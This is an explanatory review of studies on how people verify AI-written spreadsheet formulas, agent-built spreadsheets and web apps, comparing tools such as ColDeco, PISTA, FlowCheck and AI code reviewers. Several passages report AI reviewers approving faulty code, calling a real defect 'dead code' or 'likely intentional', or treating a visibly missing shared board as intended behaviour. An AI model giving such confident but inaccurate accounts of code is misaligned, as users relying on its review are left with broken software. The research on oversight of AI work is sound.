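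### Checking a formula that an AI wrote

Microsoft's research spreadsheet GridBook let people write formulas in ordinary language. Participants in its user study could see their request, the formula and the result, but they relied heavily on "eyeballing" the result instead of reading the formula or testing it systematically.

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, proposed a method called grounded abstraction matching. The AI writes code for a request, and the tool translates the code back into the kind of request that would produce it, which the user can check instead. If the shop owner asked for "income from each repair", the tool might reply with "create a column Income from the column Price". The owner could see that this leaves out refunds, add "or 0 if Status is refunded" and submit the new wording. People also learn from the reply how to phrase their next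 request.

A translation like this helps people confirm that the AI understood them, but it does not necessarily help when a sensible request gives unexpected results on the actual data, as Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues point out in *ColDeco* (2023). Their Excel add-in therefore combines plain-language descriptions with *helper columns*, which show a formula's intermediate results, and *summary rows*, which show one example from each group of rows that behave alike. *Co-audit* (2023) discusses both tools as ways to help people double-check AI output.

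Ferdowsi and colleagues give the example of a request for a column of people's initials. The AI's code takes the first letters of the first, middle and last names and joins them. The description matches the code, and the first few rows look right. The table shows two of the spreadsheet's 11 people and one of the helper columns.

| First name | Middle name | Last name | First two letters joined | Initials |
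|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher | Michael | Fleming | CM | CMF |
| William | – | Smith | EMPTY | EMPTY |

ColDeco's summary rows show the problem without scrolling. Christopher Fleming is the example for nine rows with initials, and William Smith is the example for two rows without them. To find the cause, the user splits the initials into two helper columns, one for the joined first and middle initials and one for the last initial. The joined initials are missing for William Smith. Splitting that column again gives a "W" from his first name and an error from his blank middle name. The error carries through to the final result, so anyone without a middle name gets no initials.

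To form the groups, ColDeco labels each value with simple properties, such as whether it is missing, true or positive. Rows with the same labels in every relevant column, including the intermediate ones, go into one group. In the shop's spreadsheet, repairs with a refund amount above zero would form a separate group, and the owner could check whether the formula handled the example correctly. But if a formula gave a discount on repairs over $100 when the shop's rule was $100 or more, a $100 repair would wrongly get no discount, and ColDeco would group it with cheaper repairs that rightly got none. The owner would probably see one of those cheaper repairs as the example, which wouldn't reveal the error.

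### What people found with ColDeco

Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 people to judge four formulas, with up to seven minutes for each. Two were correct, and two had faults that affected only a few rows. Participants could not see the code, which came from OpenAI's Codex, but 18 were at least moderately experienced programmers. All 24 had written spreadsheet formulas before.

People judged the correct formulas accurately in 43 of 48 attempts. For the faulty formulas, they were right in 20 of 48, wrong in 12 and out of time in 16. If the 12 wrong judgements were all acceptances, the likelihood ratio is

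**(43/48) / (12/48) ≈ 3.6**

In everyday work, however, someone who runs out of time may use the formula anyway. If everyone who ran out of time had accepted it, the ratio would fall to between 1.5 and 1.7. The correct formulas were also for simpler tasks, so either figure partly reflects task difficulty.

Ferdowsi and colleagues blame time pressure and tentatively conclude that people can diagnose such formulas correctly given enough time. That is possible, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also had no condition without ColDeco, so it could not measure how much the tool as a whole helped.

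The study compared ColDeco with and without helper columns and found no measurable improvement from the columns. For one faulty formula, six of 12 people with helper columns misjudged it, compared with three of 12 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The formula marked a television show "Yes" if it was popular enough or had a high rating from enough voters. The fault was in the last of a chain of conditions, so people had to split the formula four times to reach it, which filled the sheet with extra columns.

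Participants nevertheless rated helper columns about 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. They also rated the summary rows highly but tended to rank them below the other features, and several did not understand the grouping. One said, "I still don't know what it means." Others learned to use the grouping during the session and said they would look at it first. A label such as "rows with no middle name" might have saved participants from working out why ColDeco had separated those rows, and one participant suggested something similar.

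### Agents that build whole spreadsheets

ColDeco inspects one calculated column at a time, while an agent may add several sheets, dozens of formulas and a chart in response to one request. TableTalk (Liang and Kumar, 2025) builds the spreadsheet one feature at a time, following a plan based on how experts build spreadsheets, and offers the user three possible next steps at each turn.

In a study with 20 spreadsheet users, participants spent 112 seconds less thinking or verifying with TableTalk than with the comparison tool. Evaluators who later compared pairs of finished spreadsheets preferred TableTalk's in 42 of 60 cases. But their comments about correctness favoured each tool equally often, so TableTalk's spreadsheets were apparently better in other ways, such as structure, and not more accurate. The time saved is also hard to interpret, because participants may have spent less time deciding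 what to do next, which would be a benefit, or less time checking, which might not be.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) designed an agent that requires more of its user. They first gave eight people a simple Excel agent and asked them to work out the cost of restocking a food warehouse. The agent paused after every step, described what it had done and highlighted the cells it had changed. The participants were 26 to 30 years old, and six worked in computer science or electrical engineering.

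All eight liked being able to correct a single step, but they also ran into problems:

- Four said that highlighted cells showed what had changed but not how the agent had calculated it. Clicking through a large range to read the formulas was impractical.
- Five hesitated to make corrections because they couldn't predict what would happen to later steps or return to the earlier version.
- Three had trouble stating their requirements at the start, which left the agent to make choices they might not have wanted.
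- Everyone wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what to question.

PISTA, the agent that came out of this study, begins by listing decisions the user can change, such as what to do about missing values. It then pauses each time it changes data or a formula, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It doesn't pause separately for minor operations. At each pause, a side panel explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees one formula instead of 500 highlights. The panel also suggests questions to ask and changes to consider.

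Suppose the owner asks PISTA to calculate the March takings and then chart them against April's. The three March repairs cost $40, $35 and $60, but the shop refunded the $35. At the first pause, the panel shows a formula that adds every price in a row marked "March", for a total of $135. The owner types "leave out refunded repairs", and the total becomes $100. Because the chart depends on that figure, PISTA starts a new *branch*, where it redoes the later steps from the corrected one, and keeps the original version. The owner can switch between the two versions to see what the correction changed.

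Such a panel could also expose Reinhart and Rogoff's mistake, a range that ended too soon, because it would display the range. Someone would still have to know where the range should end.

### PISTA against an ordinary agent

Sabouri and colleagues compared PISTA with a version that had none of these features, made all its changes at once and then summarized them. Both versions used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Of the 16 participants, 12 were graduate students and the rest worked in financial analytics. All had used Excel before, most for at least a year. Eleven said they double-checked AI calculations by hand, so the group may have been more careful than most users.

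Each person did one task with each agent. One task included a price formula that looked up several products, and the other included weighting expected revenue by the probability of each sale. Each task had five parts, and a financial analyst had judged that people could finish it in 15 minutes.

| | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
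| Average length of a request | 13 words | 28 words |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.4 | 2.9 |

Participants wrote significantly shorter requests with PISTA, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. They also made significantly more points when asked what the agent had done and why. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the number of problems found, and the count includes problems the tool itself detected. They do not report how long the tasks took.

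Users' explanations are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Raters counted how many steps, reasons, formulas and specific cells each person mentioned. PISTA had just shown its users descriptions of all of these, so they could score well by repeating them. People who used the ordinary agent mostly talked about where it had gone wrong, which is what someone checking a spreadsheet most needs to know.

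Participants felt more in control with PISTA and trusted it more, but they completed only slightly more of the work. Sabouri and colleagues describe this trust as better calibrated because people had watched the agent's work. But calibrated trust should follow accuracy, which hardly changed. One participant who trusted PISTA more "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Checking less would be reasonable if the pauses had exposed most of the mistakes, but nearly half of the required parts were still incomplete or wrong at the end.

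### Taking part or reviewing afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues conclude more broadly that people oversee an agent better by taking part in its decisions than by reviewing its finished work. They write that participants caught errors that a later review would have missed. Several participants said the same, including one who noticed a discrepancy in PISTA's opening list of decisions and thought the result would otherwise have been zero. But a zero might also have stood out in the finished spreadsheet, and the experiment did not test whether participants would have noticed it there.

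The comparison changed more than the timing, because PISTA's users also had explanations, formulas, suggested questions and branches, any of which might have helped just as much after the agent had finished. A fairer test would give both groups the same panel, but would let one group see it during the work and the other only at the end. SQLucid's users did well by editing the steps of queries the AI had already completed, which suggests people can benefit from clear steps without watching the AI take them.

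Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, came closer to a test of timing. They compared three tools for analysing data with GPT-4 Turbo:

- The *chat* tool solved the whole task at once and took corrections afterwards.
- The *phase* tool first showed its assumptions about the data, then a plan, then the code, and people could edit each before moving on.
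- The *step* tool did one part of the analysis at a time and showed the assumptions, code and result for each part.

The 18 participants were all proficient in Python and did two tasks with each tool. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had altered the data so that the AI always got the task wrong at first. In one task, it had to list popular Korean dramas with a single genre, but it treated "Unknown" as a genre. Participants knew they were supposed to find mistakes. When they said they had finished, a researcher checked the answer and gave a hint if a mistake remained.

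| | Chat | Phases | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed after people thought they had finished | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks never completed correctly (of 36) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time | 9.1 min | 11.0 min | 9.8 min |

The number of hints fits the claim that taking part helps, but the differences in hints and time are not statistically significant. People felt significantly more in control with phases or steps than with chat, and found it easier to verify the results. As with PISTA, the effect on how people felt was clearer than the effect on the errors they caught.

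These participants also relied on skills that non-programmers lack. They checked the analysis mainly by reading code and inspecting the tables it produced. "You have to know how to code," said one. The phase tool also summarized the values in each column, which took less skill to check. One participant spotted the "Unknown" genre in that summary before the analysis began. A non-programmer could have done the same, though the tool showed so much information that it overwhelmed some of these experienced analysts.

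Some tools before PISTA already involved users before the analysis was finished. The step tool waited for the user between parts of the analysis. WaitGPT, another tool Sabouri and colleagues discuss, turns code into a diagram while the AI is still writing it and shows the data before and after each operation, so that people can follow the work and intervene. Sabouri and colleagues are therefore not quite accurate when they distinguish PISTA from earlier tools by saying that the user's role in those tools begins only after the agent has acted.

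Kazemitabaar and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. Several of their participants wanted to see a result before making any decisions, partly because they couldn't yet tell which decisions would matter. The researchers therefore suggest that a tool could first attempt the whole task and then take the user through it in detail. Someone who sees that the March takings are higher than the shop's bank deposits has a reason to look for refunds, but might have had no particular reason to think of them at the first pause, before the tool had calculated a total.

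### The price of each pause

Each pause takes the user's attention even when nothing is wrong, and a person using a better model has to review more steps for each mistake they could catch. According to the cost-benefit account of checking, people would eventually click through the pauses without reading them, and the agent would still record their approval.

Sabouri and colleagues suggest drawing users' attention to steps that are uncertain or have serious consequences. Choosing steps by their consequences is more practical, because an AI's confidence poorly indicates where its mistakes are. For example, an agent could always pause before deleting records or changing the definition of income, but format a heading without pausing.

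Another way to save the user's attention is to ask all the questions before the work begins. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested this with an Excel agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Plan Mode, the agent asked questions about the task and proposed a plan of up to seven short steps, which the user could change before the agent started work on the spreadsheet. In Act Mode, it started at once and the user asked for changes afterwards. The 24 participants used spreadsheets regularly and knew how to use formulas. Each did one task in each mode, such as making a household budget or choosing a film from a large table.

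People answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. With Plan Mode, 14% of their requirements came up after they had seen the agent's changes, compared with 41% in Act Mode. But planning took more time than it saved, so the average task took 10.4 minutes in Plan Mode and 8.8 in Act Mode. The finished spreadsheets had similar contents, and people were about equally satisfied with them. Kumar and colleagues did not check whether the formulas were correct, so a plan might have prevented errors that nobody noticed.

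Participants preferred Plan Mode overall, though those who had many requirements in mind from the start or liked to refine the result as they went tended to prefer Act Mode. Of the 24 participants, 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan's steps, but only two edited the plan in its panel. Ten changed the first plan if requests made in the chat are included. Microsoft has since added Plan Mode to Excel's Copilot. If the repair shop's owner used it to build the monthly report, the plan might include a step such as "add up all March repairs", and the owner could feel in control without asking whether "all" included refunded repairs.

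## Helping people check web apps through the interface: FlowCheck

*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) introduces silent failures in web apps with the example of a promotional code in an online shop. A customer types SAVE20, clicks "Apply" and sees "Discount applied!", but the total on the page stays the same. The AI's code calculates the total with 20% off and displays the message, but it never displays or saves the new total. Nothing crashes, so an owner who tries the button and reads the message will probably conclude that it works.

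Most of the tools for queries and spreadsheets describe what a program does and leave the user to spot mistakes. With FlowCheck, a research tool for web apps, the user instead specifies what should happen by clicking on the app, and the tool searches the code for ways it might not happen.

### Failures that leave an app looking normal

To see what silent failures look like, Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four apps from the same requests: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each system built a first version of each app, then added a feature, reorganized the app and changed a feature. After each stage, the researchers compared the result with expectations they had written down before the AI began.

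They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and from every system, and sorted them into five groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-level correctness | The screen does not match the data behind it | Clicking a small picture in the gallery opened a different one |
| Dropped constraints | A later change removes an earlier rule | Tasks could jump from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier request had forbidden |
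| Missing implied functionality | The app offers something that does nothing | Dropping a card on the task board's archive area did not archive it |
| Breaking changes | A later change stops something from working | Cards no longer showed their status after the task board became a whiteboard |
| Incomplete persistence | The app does not save or restore data properly | Reloading the gallery marked different pictures as favourites |

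A non-programmer could notice any of these examples by trying the right action in the app. Dropped constraints may be the easiest to miss, because the owner would have to try something the app should forbid, and try it again after each change.

FlowCheck's rules can fully express and check 11 of the 23 failures. Others, such as a failure when dropping a card on the archive, may require a check that runs the app. The study used four scripted projects, so it does not show how common each group of failures is. *Why vibe coding fails and how to fix it* (2026), from the same laboratory, DAPLab, analyzes five coding agents. It names error handling and business logic as the most serious and common problems, and warns that they are often silent.

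### Turning clicks into a rule

FlowCheck first gives an identifier to every button, box or other element that lacks one, so that it can match the screen to the code. It then opens the app with a panel on top, where the user completes a sentence saying which parts of the app should update when they take a certain action. They fill in the blanks by clicking on the app or by picking saved data and outside services from a list.

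FlowCheck turns the sentence into a rule with one of two forms:

**P(event given action) = 1**

**P(event given action) = 0**

The notation comes from probability, but the tool handles only the values 1 and 0. A 1 means the event must happen on every code path the action can start, and a 0 means it must not happen on any of them. An "if" in the code creates two paths, one for when the condition holds and one for when it doesn't. For example, a rule ending in 0 could specify that applying a promotional code never changes the number of items in the cart.

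To check a rule, FlowCheck uses CodeQL, an existing program that converts source code into a database. The database records which steps can follow which and where each value comes from. FlowCheck translates the rule into queries and runs them on this database, without running the app. It then reports whether the rule passed and which queries failed.

For the promotional code, the user picks "Apply" as the action, the total as the part that should update, and the code box as the source of the change:

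**P(total updates using the promotional code, given a click on "Apply") = 1**

This rule produces three queries, and all of them must succeed.

| Query | Faulty shop |
|---|---|
| Can a click on "Apply" lead to an update of the total? | No, the code updates only the message |
| Does every path update the total? | No, there are paths that end without doing so |
| Does the new total come from the promotional code? | There is no new total to trace |

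The rule fails, and the user learns that the button does not do what its message describes. Another rule could require the total to remain after a reload. FlowCheck would then check that the click saves the total and that the page loads the saved total when it opens.

Choosing the right rule is harder than the clicking makes it look. Suppose the AI repairs the shop so that SAVE20 lowers the total. A customer who types an invalid code should still pay the full price, so the total correctly stays the same on that path. But the rule requires an update on every path, so the repaired shop would also fail under Vir and colleagues' definitions. The user can attach a condition to the action, but only after realizing that the rule needs one.

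FlowCheck also checks where a value comes from rather than how the code calculates it. For example, the repair shop's owner could require that marking a repair as refunded updates the month's takings on the page. This would catch an app that ignores refunds, but not one that adds them to the takings instead of subtracting them.

### A test with 30 planted bugs

To test FlowCheck, Vir and colleagues had Claude Code build four apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack, each roughly 300 to 900 lines long. They wrote 14 to 21 rules for each app, then guided an AI agent to plant seven or eight subtle bugs in a copy of each, breaking about half the rules. FlowCheck caught all 30 violations and raised no false alarms.

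The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to find bugs in the same code, trying three prompts once each per model. In the shortest, they named the well-known app that the program resembled and asked whether there were any bugs. Another listed the features the user had requested, and the longest added a checklist of unusual cases to consider. Claude with the longest prompt found the most bugs, 26 of the 30, and most of the other combinations found far fewer.

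FlowCheck had the rules that the planted bugs broke, while the models had to work out from a short description what the app should do. So the result is good evidence that FlowCheck translates its rules correctly for code of this kind, but much weaker evidence that an owner with FlowCheck would find more bugs than an owner who asks Claude.

The models were good at finding bugs confined to a few lines, such as a wrong fixed value. They often missed bugs that affected only one path. In the Airbnb-like app, the total cost updated for up to four guests but not for more. They also missed bugs that arose between two parts of a program when each part looked reasonable alone. In the Amazon-like app, applying a promotional code reset a summary of the cart to zero, and the checkout later relied on that summary.

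Sometimes a model found the faulty code but dismissed the fault. One bug stopped one type of customer from saving a laptop as a favourite. A model replied that the app set every customer's type to "free", so the code for enterprise customers was "dead code, not a defect". It may have been right that no current customer would meet the bug, but FlowCheck counts a path whether or not anyone can reach it. Less convincingly, a model judged a missing quantity limit on some products "likely intentional" because a comment in the code described the limit as specific to one product. These replies came with the longest request, which made the models read more of the code but also made them more likely to accept it as correct.

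### Nobody has tested the rules with users

No end users took part in either study. Vir and colleagues plan to test FlowCheck with vibe coders, but there is no evidence yet on whether they would write the right rules, think of cases such as refunds, or understand why a rule failed. The oracle problem also remains, because an owner who states rules instead of judging results still has to know what should happen.

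An AI can also write the rules. Vir and colleagues tried this three times per model with the Amazon-like app, which had seven planted bugs. Many of the rules were invalid, usually because the model had invented a name or made a small mistake in the notation. Only 34% to 44% of Claude's rules were valid in each run. Still, writing rules seemed to help the models find more bugs. Claude found six instead of five, DeepSeek five instead of three, and Gemini four instead of three. These differences are small, and rules that an AI derives from faulty code may repeat the code's mistakes, as tests written by the same AI can.

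The test apps were also simpler than many real ones. They used plain JavaScript, and FlowCheck cannot fully check apps made with popular frameworks such as React and Vue, which create most of the page while the app is running. It also cannot confirm exact results from an outside service or detect timing problems, such as two customers booking the same slot at the same moment. The apps kept their data in the browser, so the evaluation did not cover server flaws such as the missing access rules in Lovable apps.

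Within those limits, FlowCheck has one advantage over asking an AI: it always gives the same answer for the same rule and code. An owner could therefore rerun old rules after every change and catch some dropped constraints, though Vir and colleagues have not yet built a way to update the rules as an app changes.

### Asking a second AI for a review

Asking another AI to look for bugs requires no special tool, but the reviewer needs to know what the program is supposed to do. Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on AI reviewers that had no specification. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each model reviewed each function five times.

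Claude found all of the textbook bugs every time, including a mistake in the leap-year rule. It was less reliable when the code broke a professional convention. Of those five bugs, it found three in every review and a fourth in four of the five reviews, but it never found the fifth, a wrong method for estimating interest rates. In all five reviews of that function, Claude raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

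The third experiment compared four AI tools on five more conventions. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each bug.

| What the code got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
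| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude presented the swapped figures as the official rule in all five reviews and approved the code. A pilot who couldn't program might still have spotted the error in a plain-language description.

Zietsman also wrote examples of correct behaviour to run as tests, and these caught every bug in all three experiments. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because Zietsman knew where the bugs were and aimed the examples at them. The experiments are also tiny, and Zietsman chose conventions that models were unlikely to know. Still, they explain why detection can range from 0% to 100% with the same reviewer. A reviewer that has only the code can compare it with common knowledge, but not with a requirement nobody has mentioned, so the owner of the repair shop would have to tell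 the reviewer the shop's own rules.

Using a model from another company as the reviewer helps only sometimes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude. One review by Claude plus one by another company's model found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap reviewer from another company did no better than Claude. Agreement between models is also weak confirmation. In *PROBE* (2026), ten leading models searched the code of 20 projects and tended to find the same bugs as each other, but not the ones the projects' maintainers had fixed.

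An AI reviewer that rewrites a program can make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other's solutions to 116 programming problems and returned final versions without running the code. Claude's reviews raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that worked from 72% to 90%. GPT-5.5's reviews repaired three of Claude's programs but broke 13, which lowered the share that worked from 91% to 83%. A non-programmer could therefore ask the reviewer for a list of problems first, and keep a copy of the working version before accepting any changes.

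### How much newer models find

AI reviewers improved quickly during 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 known bugs in changes to open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 named 48% of the bugs in its five most serious comments, and five months later Claude Opus 5 named 72%. However, results vary greatly with the bugs and the setup. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems found only about a third of known defects. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight leading models found between 33% and 78% of real security flaws.

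Knowledge of the project still matters. When the models in *Lights-off* reviewed a large company's private code, bug detection fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs could not be recognized from the changed lines alone. All the models were also misled into approving a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for controlling browsers, because a comment and the summary of the change both described what the code was meant to do.

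These tests gave the reviewer a particular change to inspect, but the owner of a finished app is more likely to ask an AI to try the app and fix whatever is wrong. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests on 200 open-source web apps. Each app had a real bug that appeared only after a series of user actions, and each request named an area of the app without mentioning the bug. The best agent, running Grok 4.6, fixed 59% of the bugs, and agents running Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each fixed 56.5%.

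One of the apps, Focalboard, had a fault much like the promotional code's. When a user shared a project board with a colleague, everything looked right to the sender, but the board never appeared in the colleague's menu. Yao and colleagues examined four agents that reached the colleague's screen, where the board was visibly missing. Two recognized the bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5, a newer model, decided that the behaviour was intended because the app's existing tests did not expect the menu to change.

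Without an instruction to test the app in a browser as a user would, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser in only two of the 200 tasks, and GLM 5.3 in six. Adding this instruction to the request, which anyone can do, raised GLM 5.3's success rate from 31.5% to 43.5%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's only from 39.5% to 42%.

Trying the app also reduces false alarms, which *SWEeper-Bench* did not count. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 look for bugs in 102 apps that Claude Code had built.

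| How Claude looked for bugs | Share of known bugs found | Share of reports that matched a known bug |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code only | 36% | 11% |
| Using the app in a browser | 43% | 38% |

Nearly nine in ten bug reports from reading the code matched no known bug, and a non-programmer would have little way to tell which reports were right. Some of the unmatched reports may have described real bugs that the researchers had missed, although people and AI models had searched the apps repeatedly.

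AI models are particularly likely to miss unstated rules. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to list what needed testing in 100 apps built mostly by Lovable. The lists covered 76% to 83% of the features that human testers had identified, but only 40% to 54% of the rules that a sensible app should follow even if nobody states them, such as not letting two people book the same room at overlapping times. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. The repair shop's owner knows what happens when two customers arrive for the same slot, and can add a rule against double-booking to the list.

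Agents fix many more bugs when someone tells them what is wrong. Yao and colleagues gave five of their agents a short description of each bug and the behaviour the user should see instead. Each then fixed about 96% of the bugs, up from between 35% and 52%. The description for Focalboard was two sentences long, and the second covered only what the colleague should see, which was the shared board in the menu on the left. A non-programmer could write that sentence, but would first have to log in as the colleague and notice that the board was missing.
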